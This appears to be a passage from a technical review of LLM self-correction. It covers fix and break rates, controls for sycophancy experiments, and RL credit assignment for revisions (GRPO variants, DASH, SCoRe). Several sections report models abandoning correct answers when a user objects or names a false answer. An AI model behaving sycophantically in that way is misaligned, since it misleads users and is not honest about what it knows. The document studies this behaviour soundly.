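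The copies differ clearly in accuracy here, but they would differ less on an easier test. If 90 per cent of first answers were right, revised accuracy would be 68 per cent before training, 79.5 per cent for copy A and 83.5 per cent for copy B. Most of the improvement would come from changing answers less often, and all three scores would be below the 90 per cent of a model that never changed an answer.

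Real models can differ in the same way. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports that on BoolQ, OLMo-3.1-32B gained 1.7 points from revision and Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.1. The published counts give sensitivities of 1.37 for OLMo and 1.22 for Llama, a gap that samples of this size could produce by chance. Their thresholds differ more, at 1.50 and 0.99, so by this measure OLMo did better mainly because it changed less. However, the odds ratios are 18.1 and 9.3, which suggests a real difference in discrimination. Sensitivity and the odds ratio assume differently shaped distributions of evidence, and they diverge when a rate is close to zero, as OLMo's break rate of 1.4 per cent is.

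Dong and colleagues provide evidence that training can move the threshold alone. They made models readier to act by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, then trained four models to imitate their own shifted copies. The thresholds moved, but sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. Training on correct labels raised sensitivity as well as moving the threshold.

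Sensitivity and the threshold can be separated only approximately. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated what share of them were. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent moved the threshold by 1.19 on average and sensitivity by only 0.14, but the change in sensitivity was distinguishable from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. The threshold also depended as much on the prompt as on the model, so two models' thresholds can be compared only if both models are given the same wording.

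On questions with more than two possible answers, the fix rate depends on both noticing an error and finding the right replacement. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates the two for a system that flags doubtful claims and rewrites them. The fix rate is the share of wrong claims that are flagged, multiplied by the share of those that the rewrite corrects. The break rate is the share of right claims that are flagged, multiplied by the share of those that the rewrite makes wrong. If the model never learned the relevant fact, it can repair almost no claims without a reference value, and better detection doesn't improve accuracy. To measure discrimination when there are more than two possible answers, an experimenter should therefore count every wrong answer the model changed, even if the new answer is also wrong.

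### Dividing by all questions or by group

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how many correct judgements a model abandons after a false counter-claim and divides that number by the total number of trials. A model that is initially right less often can get a lower figure simply because it has fewer correct judgements to abandon.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes as shares of all questions. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.5 per cent of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9.3 per cent, so Gemini appears slightly worse. But Haiku had answered only 11 per cent of the questions correctly at first, and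 Gemini 34 per cent. Haiku therefore changed 77 per cent of its right first answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 27 per cent.

Haiku nevertheless gained 2.5 points from revision. It lost 17 of its 22 right answers but fixed 22 of its 178 wrong ones. After revision it was right on 23 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12 per cent of those it had first answered wrongly. If the second answer had been unrelated to the first, both figures would have been about 13.5 per cent, its overall accuracy after revision. The 23 per cent figure is based on only 22 questions, so the results are compatible with a model that simply answered again from scratch.

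Separate rates for right and wrong answers can also mislead if the questions differ in difficulty. A model might get 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. When challenged, it changes 10 per cent of its easy answers and 50 per cent of its hard ones, regardless of whether they are right. Over the whole set it changes 45 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones, an odds ratio of 3.3, but within each level of difficulty the ratio is 1 because its changes depend only on difficulty. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models switched more often when their original answer was wrong, and suggests that low confidence makes them easier to sway, which would fit this pattern. Measuring easy and hard questions separately would help to show whether a model is detecting errors or only difficulty. In *Correction and Corruption*, rates estimated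 separately by difficulty also predicted the effect of revision on a new mix of arithmetic problems better than pooled rates did.

### Controls

A model can appear to discriminate between its right and wrong answers without checking them. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its second answer is an independent draw, it will change 70 per cent of its wrong answers and 30 per cent of its right ones. The odds of changing a wrong answer are then 5.4 times the odds of changing a right one. To detect this effect, an experimenter needs a neutral repeat, which asks the question again without any sign of doubt. Discrimination is evidence that reflection or the challenge helped only if it exceeds the discrimination found in the neutral repeat. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares the designs of recent studies and notes that some challenge the model but include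 no condition without pressure.

Comparing a challenge without content, such as "Are you sure?", with simply asking the question again shows the effect of expressing doubt. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, and that neither challenging nor asking again corrected wrong answers. It also found that, for short factual answers, most of the influence usually attributed to a user's disagreement came from the specific answer the user stated.

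Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* by re-examining SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards. At the two weakest levels of objection, only the earlier objections named an answer. When the researchers added a named answer to the later ones, models followed the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When both sets of objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

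An experiment that suggests answers to the model should suggest both right and wrong ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares each original answer with the answers given after a correct opinion and after an incorrect one, and reports separately how often right and wrong answers change. SycEval also records whether each change corrects an answer or makes it wrong, but its overall sycophancy rate includes both. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts correcting a mistake after a valid challenge as sycophancy.

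Small details of the procedure also affect how often a model gives way. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about reply format from the challenge to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same questions, although the wording of the instruction also differed slightly. They used filler text of matched length to control for reply length. They also sampled 20 replies per question, because a model that gives way in a fifth of its replies may not do so in its most likely reply.

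Another control is to start every condition from the same stored first answers. *Correction and Corruption* did this with 357 programs that passed their tests. Revision broke 28 of them, and 100 when the model also received material from another model. Only the added material differed, so it must account for the increase. But all 357 programs were right to begin with, so the experiment could not measure how often revision fixes wrong answers. A test needs enough right and wrong first answers to estimate both rates, and their proportions must be known. The identity can then give the expected accuracy for any other value of p, provided that the rates stay the same.

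Freezing the answers is especially useful for comparing a model before and after training, because training changes which errors remain. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after three rounds, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68 per cent of its errors and DeepSeek about 20 per cent. Calculation mistakes made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's, and the paper proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but harder ones to fix. If so, training that removes easy errors could lower a model's fix rate without weakening its ability to correct. A frozen set avoids this problem by keeping the errors the same. But progress on old mistakes may not carry over to new ones, as with Kumar and colleagues' Pair-SFT model, so a study of training must also test the model on its own new answers.

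Finally, a revision procedure should be compared with the two reference policies from the earlier derivation, always keeping the first answer and always changing it. Unless it beats the better of the two, the results don't show that it chooses usefully between keeping and changing. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compares programs that decide whether to ask for a revision with two similar policies, always keeping the first answer and always accepting the revised one. Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on Corr2Cause, a yes-or-no test of causal reasoning, rose from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent when it revised every answer. When the program decided whether to ask for a revision, accuracy stayed at 56.1 per cent because the program blocked the useful revisions.

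Qwen3-Coder may have made even that large gain by moving towards one constant answer, without finding particular errors. Three other models in the study began at exactly 84.77 per cent on Corr2Cause, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question and that this answer was usually right. On tests where one answer is right so often, a policy of always giving it is also worth comparing.

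### Telling a model to keep or to switch

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* also reports an experiment in which eleven models revised their own frozen first answers to BoolQ questions under five instructions. One instruction, called neutral, asked the model to check for consistency and change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others encouraged keeping the answer, one more strongly than the other, and two encouraged switching if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

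All five instructions lowered mean accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. More forceful instructions to switch increased changes from correct to incorrect answers more than changes from incorrect to correct ones. Revision also often reduced Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the correct answer.

The published curves show fixes and breaks as shares of all questions, so they don't establish that pressure to switch made the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the study's wider BoolQ results, between 78 and 91 per cent of first answers were right. Suppose 85 per cent are right, and an instruction raises both the share of wrong answers fixed and the share of right answers broken by 10 points. Breaks then grow by 8.5 per cent of all questions and fixes by 1.5 per cent. A lower threshold for changing answers could therefore produce the pattern on its own. The experiment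 does show that wording changes the balance between fixes and breaks, though the study gives no uncertainty intervals for the five averages. The neutral instruction also favours keeping the answer, so the design has no truly neutral repeat.

### Where an unaided second look helps

Across its wider set of open-weight models, the same study found that accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Stav and colleagues found more consistent gains on tasks chosen because a model might be able to check its own work.

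Their clearest success was on satisfiability problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. An assignment is hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed 65.66 per cent of errors on average across five models. Mistral Large corrected about half of its wrong answers but made 6 per cent of its right ones wrong, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74 per cent of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. However, the revision prompt included an instruction to verify the assignment clause by clause, which the first prompt lacked. Some of the gain may therefore come from better instructions, which would be consistent with Huang and colleagues' argument about well-designed prompts.

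Stav and colleagues then looked at 23 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The average gain from revision correlated with how easy the answers were to verify, as rated by two language models (ρ = 0.65), and with the amount of reasoning required (ρ = 0.54). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and fell by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which were rated low on both scales. First-answer accuracy was almost unrelated to the gain (ρ = 0.05), so differences in difficulty do not explain the pattern.

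A high rate of change was not always harmful. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick out target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7 per cent of its clues, and its mean score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0 per cent, but its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29. Many clues can work in this game, so a replacement can be better even when the original was not wrong.

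*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with voting. The method samples eight solutions to a mathematics problem, takes each through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction, and chooses the most common final answer. The paper reports how often the correction step changes an answer, and also its net benefit, which is the share of all solutions it fixes minus the share it breaks. For some models and rounds, the net benefit was negative even though the vote became more accurate. This can happen because breaking one solution need not change the vote. Suppose one question has one right solution and two that share a wrong answer, while two other questions have three right solutions each. Fixing a solution to the first question makes its vote right, and breaking one solution to each of the others still leaves them with two right solutions out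 of three. The correction step has then broken two solutions and fixed only one, but the vote is right on one more question.

The measure also compares answers only immediately before and after the correction step, so it misses changes made in the continuation step, which can rewrite the solution in each round. On the MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 per cent with a vote over eight ordinary solutions and 58.0 per cent with the full method. Without the written critique of errors, it still scored 55.6 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from repeatedly rewriting the solutions.

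## Which tokens receive the credit for a revision

To train a model on its revisions, a developer has to turn the score for an exchange into an advantage for every token the model wrote. The simplest method uses one score for the whole exchange, so the tokens of a wrong first answer receive credit whenever the revised answer is right. More precise methods score each attempt separately or restrict the update to certain tokens.

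### Four exchanges

Suppose GRPO samples four exchanges for one question, one for each combination of right and wrong first and revised answers. A final-correctness reward gives 1 to the two exchanges that end with a right answer and 0 to the other two. The mean and standard deviation of these rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Trajectory-level credit applies each exchange's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. Attempt-level credit scores each answer by its own correctness and compares it only with answers from the same attempt, first or revised.

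| First answer → revised answer | Trajectory-level, both answers | Attempt-level, first answer | Attempt-level, revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right → right | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong → wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right → wrong | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With trajectory-level credit, the update makes the wrong first answer in the top row more likely and the right first answer in the bottom row less likely. Across the group, one wrong first answer becomes more likely and the other less likely, and the same is true of the two right ones. On net, the update therefore doesn't train the model to answer correctly the first time.

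That follows from the reward, which pays only for the last answer. In this group, the last answer was right half the time whether the first was right or wrong. In general, a right first answer leads to an average reward of 1 − break rate and a wrong one to an average equal to the fix rate, so being right first is worth

1 − break rate − fix rate.

If the model breaks 10 per cent of its right first answers and fixes 30 per cent of its wrong ones, a right first answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3, where a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Over many samples, trajectory-level credit will therefore favour right first answers. But in a small group chance can easily outweigh this difference of 0.6, and the difference shrinks as the model gets better at fixing its errors. If the two rates add up to more than 1, as they do for a model that always reverses its yes-or-no answers,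 a wrong first answer earns more than a right one.

Attempt-level credit removes this problem from the first answer, but it leaves the revised answer's advantage in this group unchanged. A revision that finds the error and one that switches blindly to the right answer still both get +1. Attempt-level credit also fails to reward a wrong first answer for clearly written working that may make the error easy to find.

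### Weighting the attempts

*Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to models that may make up to K attempts at a problem, where the aim is to succeed by attempt K. After each attempt, a program reports whether the answer was right. The exchange stops at the first right answer, so the model never revises one and breaks cannot occur.

The paper compares three versions of GRPO. The trajectory-level version gives every token in an exchange the same advantage, based on whether any attempt succeeded. The naive attempt-level version scores each attempt separately and compares it only with the same-numbered attempt in other exchanges that got that far. The third version, Calibrated Attempt-Level GRPO (CAL-GRPO), also gives each attempt a weight.

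The weights correct a bias towards early attempts. With two attempts, the chance of success is

p + (1 − p) × f,

where p is the chance that the first attempt is right and f is the fix rate. Raising p by one point adds only 1 − f points to the total, because the second attempt would have rescued some of those problems anyway. Raising f by one point adds 1 − p points, because only that share of exchanges reaches a second attempt. The naive method weights second attempts correctly, since they enter the update only when they occur, but it gives first attempts a weight of 1 where the aim calls for 1 − f. If p is 0.5 and f is 0.75, an improvement in first attempts is worth half as much as an equal improvement in second attempts, yet the naive method gives it twice the weight.

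An exact method would give each attempt a credit of

r + (1 − r) × V,

where r is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and V is the chance that a later attempt will succeed, given what the model has written so far. A wrong first attempt would then earn V. Trajectory-level credit gives it the same amount on average, but as 1 after some failures and 0 after others, which makes the updates noisier.

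Because V is hard to calculate for each failed attempt, Ildiz and colleagues estimate later success from the rest of the group. With two attempts, V becomes f, and the credit for the first attempt becomes r + (1 − r) × f, or f + (1 − f) × r. The leading f is the same for every exchange, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. What remains is the attempt's own score multiplied by 1 − f. For K attempts, the weight of attempt k is

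w_k = (1 − f_(k+1)) × (1 − f_(k+2)) × … × (1 − f_K),

where f_j is the success rate at attempt j among the exchanges that reach it. The last attempt has a weight of 1. The method divides each weight by the average weight, to keep the overall size of the updates similar, and multiplies the result by the naive advantage.

The table applies the three methods to an invented group of eight exchanges. Four succeed on the first attempt, three succeed on the second, and one fails both times. The weights are 0.25 for first attempts and 1 for second attempts, or 0.4 and 1.6 after dividing by their average.

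| Attempt | Trajectory-level | Naive attempt-level | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first attempt (4 exchanges) | +0.38 | +1.00 | +0.40 |
| Wrong first attempt, later fixed (3) | +0.38 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Right second attempt (3) | +0.38 | +0.58 | +0.92 |
| Wrong first attempt, never fixed (1) | −2.65 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Wrong second attempt (1) | −2.65 | −1.73 | −2.77 |

The model fixed three wrong first attempts. Trajectory-level credit reinforces those attempts as strongly as it reinforces right ones. Both attempt-level methods discourage them, but the calibrated method discourages them less and puts most of its weight on the second attempts.

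Ildiz and colleagues prove that their weights give the correct update on average if the model's response at each attempt depends only on the problem and the number of earlier attempts, not on what those attempts contained. This strong assumption excludes correction in the ordinary sense, in which the model reads its earlier solution and finds the fault. When a model does read its earlier solution, the group average doesn't account for some wrong answers being easier to repair than others. The proof also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the experiments include.

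The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the MATH problems and on text mazes, where it must write out a valid path. On MATH with two attempts, the calibrated method had the highest success rate, followed by the naive method and the trajectory-level method. The naive method needed the fewest attempts, but the calibrated method succeeded more often on the second attempt after failing the first. In the smallest mazes, all three methods approached perfect scores, and the calibrated method improved fastest. In the largest, it also reached the highest score. The paper presents these results as training curves. Each MATH curve comes from a single run, while the two-attempt results for the smallest and largest mazes average five runs.

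On an artificial path-finding task that accepted only shortest routes, the calibrated method again did best, but this time the naive method did worse than trajectory-level credit. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that the naive method penalizes failed first attempts even when they help a later attempt succeed.

The calibrated method's higher success rate at second attempts is weaker evidence of better correction than it appears. A method that solves more problems at the first attempt leaves harder ones for the second, so the naive method's second attempts may have been at harder problems. This may explain part of the gap in second attempts, but it cannot explain the calibrated method's higher total. The message after a failure also instructed the model to review its attempts and then solve the problem again from scratch, so some of the successful second attempts may have been fresh solutions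 that made little use of the first.

### Updating only the reflection

Bensal et al. and Li et al., whose training on failures is described above, narrow the credit further by rewarding only the tokens in a successful reflection. Bensal et al. set the advantage of all other tokens to zero, a technique called masking, because they want the model to learn to reflect in general rather than specialize in one task. Li et al. have the model write its reply under two headings, "Analysis" and "Corrected Solution", and use a program to limit the update to the text between the headings.

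Much of the gain from Li and colleagues' method came from the mask. When they updated all the tokens instead, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. The larger model then scored 76.1 per cent, below the 76.4 per cent it scored with ordinary GRPO. These scores again come from single attempts at new problems, so they do not show that masking improved correction.

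A mask selects the tokens that enter the update, but the update also affects other tokens, because the same parameters produce the first answer, the reflection and the revised answer. Making certain reflections more likely therefore also changes how the model answers. This would explain why Bensal and colleagues' models improved on the first try, although first answers never received credit. The researchers suspect that better reflection helps the models' reasoning in general. A greater readiness to change answers could spread in the same way, including to exchanges in which the first answer was right.

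Masking also does not separate reflections that identify the error from those that only suggest a different approach, since both earn the same reward if the retry succeeds. Over many samples, training will favour whichever kind leads to success more often. That should usually be the kind that identifies the error, but its advantage may be small on problems that the model can often solve by starting again, which Li and colleagues deliberately choose.

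Bensal and colleagues observe that their trained models write shorter, clearer and more general reflections. A general reflection may contain a lesson that applies to many problems, or it may be less specific about what went wrong. Because both studies train only on failures, the model gets no practice in reflecting on an answer and finding no fault with it.

### Comparing revisions of the same answer

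Repeating a right answer is usually easier than correcting a wrong one. When revisions of different first answers share a baseline, their advantages partly reflect this difference in difficulty. Suppose half of a model's first answers are right, and it keeps 90 per cent of its right answers and fixes 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Its revised answers then have an average score of 0.55. The table compares each outcome with this average and with the average for revisions of the same first answer, before any division by the standard deviation.

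| Outcome | Score minus the average for all revisions | Score minus the average for the same first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| Break | −0.55 | −0.90 |
| Fix | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| Still wrong | −0.55 | −0.20 |

For the second comparison, a developer samples several revisions of the same first answer and treats them as a group. Li and colleagues sample 12 revisions of each stored wrong answer, and Ren and colleagues' CIPO groups revisions of right solutions as well as wrong ones. Because every revision in a group starts from the same first answer, that answer cannot be the reason one scored better than another. Fixes and breaks are less common here, so they receive the advantages of largest magnitude. Keeping a right answer receives little credit because the model usually does so anyway.

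Like any such baseline, this one reduces noise without changing the average update, so the reward still favors the same behavior after each kind of first answer. Keeping a wrong answer always scores 0 and changing it scores 0 or 1, so changing it never scores lower. Keeping a right answer scores 1 and changing it scores 0. The best policy within any one group is therefore always to change or always to keep.

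In use, the model can revise wrong answers and keep right ones only if the question, its own working or the challenge contains evidence of whether the first answer was wrong. If the model can't distinguish the two cases, the updates from right and wrong first answers oppose each other, and the threshold derived earlier determines whether the reward reinforces keeping or changing the first answer.

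### Revision inside one chain of reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and often reconsider within it. On the remainder problem, a model might reach 3, write "Wait", recalculate and get 1, then write "Wait" again and return to 3. The chain ends on the right answer, so if other chains in the group fail, ordinary GRPO gives all its tokens the same positive advantage. The update reinforces the first "Wait", which led the model away from the right answer, as much as the second, which led it back. If the chain had stopped at 1, the update would have discouraged all of it, including the working that first produced 3.

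In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often such reconsideration changes the answer, using 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every place where a chain states a possible answer, which they call a candidate. Human reviewers accepted about 94 per cent of a sample of 426 candidates. The researchers call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection, and they classified each reflection by whether the candidates before and after it were right.

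More than 90 per cent of reflections either confirmed a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. But these shares include repeated confirmations of the same right answer, which are common. Qwen3-8B reconsidered more on easier problems, where it had less to correct. It stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per chain on the relatively easy MATH500 problems, compared with 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025 problems.

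Most reflections changed nothing, but reflection looks more useful when its gains are compared with the number of wrong first candidates. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right 81.2 per cent of the time and its final answer 84.7 per cent. Reconsideration therefore added 3.5 points when only 18.8 per cent of first candidates were wrong, so the model fixed at least 19 per cent of them. The same calculation gives minimum fix rates of 7 to 17 per cent for the other seven models. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, it used 29.9 per cent fewer tokens but lost 3.8 points of accuracy.

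The study also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first candidate rose by 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves mainly the first candidate rather than the quality of reflection.

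The figures support the conclusion about first candidates better than the one about reflection. Suppose that training raises first-candidate accuracy from 60 to 67.7 per cent and the gain from reflection from 3.0 to 3.1 points. Reflection then corrects a net 9.6 per cent of wrong first candidates, up from 7.5, because there are fewer of them. The remaining errors may also be harder to correct. Correction could therefore improve somewhat even if the gain from reflection stays nearly constant.

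To vary the amount of reflection in supervised training, the researchers cut chains off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and trained two models on each version with the same number of tokens. Training on chains cut at the sixth candidate raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points over training on chains cut at the first. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per chain.

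Showing the models more successful corrections did not help either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training problems whose example chain included a correction from a wrong candidate to a right one, from none to all of them. The models' chance of following a wrong candidate with a right one showed no consistent trend, staying between 5.0 and 5.9 per cent for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and between 3.6 and 4.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Imitating corrections was no better than imitating confirmations, although another model had written the chains in both cases.

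### Separate credit for each segment

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, use the candidates inside a chain to assign credit during reinforcement learning. Their method, DASH (Drift-Aware advantage SHaping), looks for phrases such as "the answer is" and for boxed results, checks each candidate against the stored solution, and divides the chain into segments that end at the candidates. If A is the advantage that GRPO would give the whole chain, a token after the first candidate receives

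+|A| × d if its segment ends on a right answer

−|A| × w if its segment ends on a wrong answer.

The formula also has scale factors for the two cases, which equal 1 in the main GRPO version. The factor d shrinks when the model repeatedly confirms the same right answer, so that each confirmation does not receive full credit. The factor w rises from 1 to at most 3 within a segment that ends on a wrong answer, so later tokens receive a larger penalty.

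Separate rules apply to the reasoning before the first candidate answer. This reasoning receives the ordinary advantage if the chain ends on a right answer, and no update if the chain never reaches one. If the chain reaches a right answer but ends on a wrong one, which Lee and colleagues call answer drift, the early reasoning receives a small positive advantage.

Suppose a chain on the remainder problem reaches 3, checks and confirms it, then checks again and ends on 1. If the size of A is 1, the two methods assign these advantages.

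| Part of the chain | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Working up to the first 3 | −1 | about +0.1 |
| Check that confirms 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Check that ends on 1 | −1 | −1, falling to −3 |

The method now encourages the part of the chain that reaches the right answer and discourages the part that moves away from it. But as with the revised answers in the four-exchange example, the sign of the credit depends only on whether a segment ends with the right answer, so a segment that corrects an error and one that repeats a right answer both receive positive credit. Under the published definitions, even the first confirmation of 3 receives full credit, because the reduction begins only after an earlier positive segment.

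DASH also changes the reward. A chain that reaches the right answer but then abandons it for a wrong one scores higher than a chain that never reaches it, and the extra credit is larger when the part after the switch is a smaller share of the chain. A group in which every chain ends wrong can therefore still produce an update if some of them reached the right answer along the way. If every chain ends right, the rewards are equal and A is zero, so even a chain that went through several wrong answers receives no correction.

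Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B on 16,500 mathematics problems and tested DASH with two optimizers, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation or by the length of each output. With Dr. GRPO, they halved the credit for positive segments and kept w at 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
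|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.48 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

DASH raised the average by 0.5 points with GRPO and 1.3 with Dr. GRPO. On two other models, adding DASH to GRPO raised the average by 1.5 points for OLMO-3-think and 4.1 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The result on AIME 2025 is the least convincing. According to the paper, models drift from right to wrong most often on that test, so DASH should help most there. According to its conclusion, DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but Dr. GRPO scored 2.8 points higher without DASH than with it. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem, and the gain on AIME 2024 is equally uncertain.

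The researchers ran an ablation, removing one component at a time. Without the partial reward for drifting chains, the average for GRPO with DASH fell from 57.5 to 54.6 per cent, below both ordinary GRPO and the untrained model. Without the rising penalty, it fell to 55.3 per cent. These results suggest that the improvement came from the combination, and the paper does not show that segment-level credit alone improves on a single advantage for the whole chain.

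Lee and colleagues also checked whether DASH improved self-correction. Among AIME chains that had contained a wrong candidate answer, the share that ended correctly, a within-chain fix rate, was often higher for models trained with DASH than for models trained without it. Their comparison of trained models omits the corresponding break rate, which would show whether DASH reduced the drift it penalizes.

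The researchers count phrases associated with unproductive reasoning. Compared with Dr. GRPO alone, adding DASH reduced expressions of doubt by 14 per cent and statements announcing a change of approach by 41 per cent, while the reasoning chains stayed about the same length. Phrases that point out a contradiction, such as "can't be right", became 13 per cent more common. The researchers interpret these as productive self-monitoring, because accuracy rose on average. But on AIME 2025 such phrases increased by a third while accuracy fell, so their frequency alone does not show that the model is finding real errors.

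Both studies detect a revision only after the model has stated a candidate answer. On the remainder problem, a model might notice a mistake in calculating 4 × 6 × 8 before it has named any remainder. Kang and colleagues do not count that as a reflection, and DASH treats everything before the first candidate answer as one segment. A "Wait" in that segment receives the same credit whether it leads the model to correct an error or interrupts correct working.

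## Bonuses for improving on the first answer

A final-correctness reward gives the same one point for keeping a right answer as for fixing a wrong one, no matter how training divides the credit. An improvement bonus adds a term to the reward for the difference in correctness between the revised answer and the first. The idea comes from SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed in 2024 after their attempts to teach self-correction by imitation had achieved little.

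### Collapse into not changing

When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second of two attempts, the model learned to repeat its first answer, a result they call behavior collapse. Both attempts improved together, although they had expected the second to improve more because the update used only its tokens.

On the training problems, the model earned as much reward for repeating a good first answer as for improving a poor one, but only learning to improve helps with a new problem that it initially gets wrong. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in meta-learning, where a model memorizes the answers to its training tasks instead of learning how to use new examples.

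The collapse also tends to reinforce itself. The same parameters produce both attempts, so training the second also improves the first. As first answers improve, copying them earns credit more often. Meanwhile, the training data contain fewer fixes. If a model changes 2 per cent of its answers and one change in five is a fix, a batch of 512 exchanges (the size used on mathematics) contains about two fixes for the update to reinforce.

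### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe's first stage again rewards only the second attempt, but it adds a strong drift penalty that keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The penalty's coefficient is 0.1 on mathematics, ten times that of the ordinary drift penalty, and 0.25 on programming. The model can no longer raise its reward by improving its first answers and copying them, so it has to write second answers that are better than its first. Kumar and colleagues admit that this may look wasteful, since better first attempts should lead to better second ones, but they want a starting point at which the two attempts are no longer coupled.

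However, the first stage doesn't require the model to use its first answer. A model that ignored that answer and solved the problem from scratch would earn the same reward, and it could do so with skill that the drift penalty prevents it from using in the first attempt.

The second stage trains both attempts. If r1 and r2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first attempt earns r1 and the second earns

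r2 + α(r2 − r1).

The second term is the improvement bonus, for which Kumar and colleagues recommend a multiplier α above 1. They used 10 for both mathematics and programming. A second attempt therefore earns 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In some experiments they also had the model revise first answers sampled from the original model, which was especially useful when training data were limited.

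### Results

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They tested the second model on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. The figures are shares of all problems.

| Test and model | First answer right | Revised answer right | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
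| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. The paper doesn't divide this improvement into fixes and breaks, but by subtraction, 14.4 points came from fewer breaks and 1.2 from more fixes. On the 500 test problems, breaks fell from 79 to 7 while fixes rose from 23 to 29. On HumanEval, the same calculation gives an improvement of 9.2 points, with 7.3 from more fixes and 1.9 from fewer breaks. On its 164 problems, fixes rose from 13 to 25 and breaks fell from 8 to 5.

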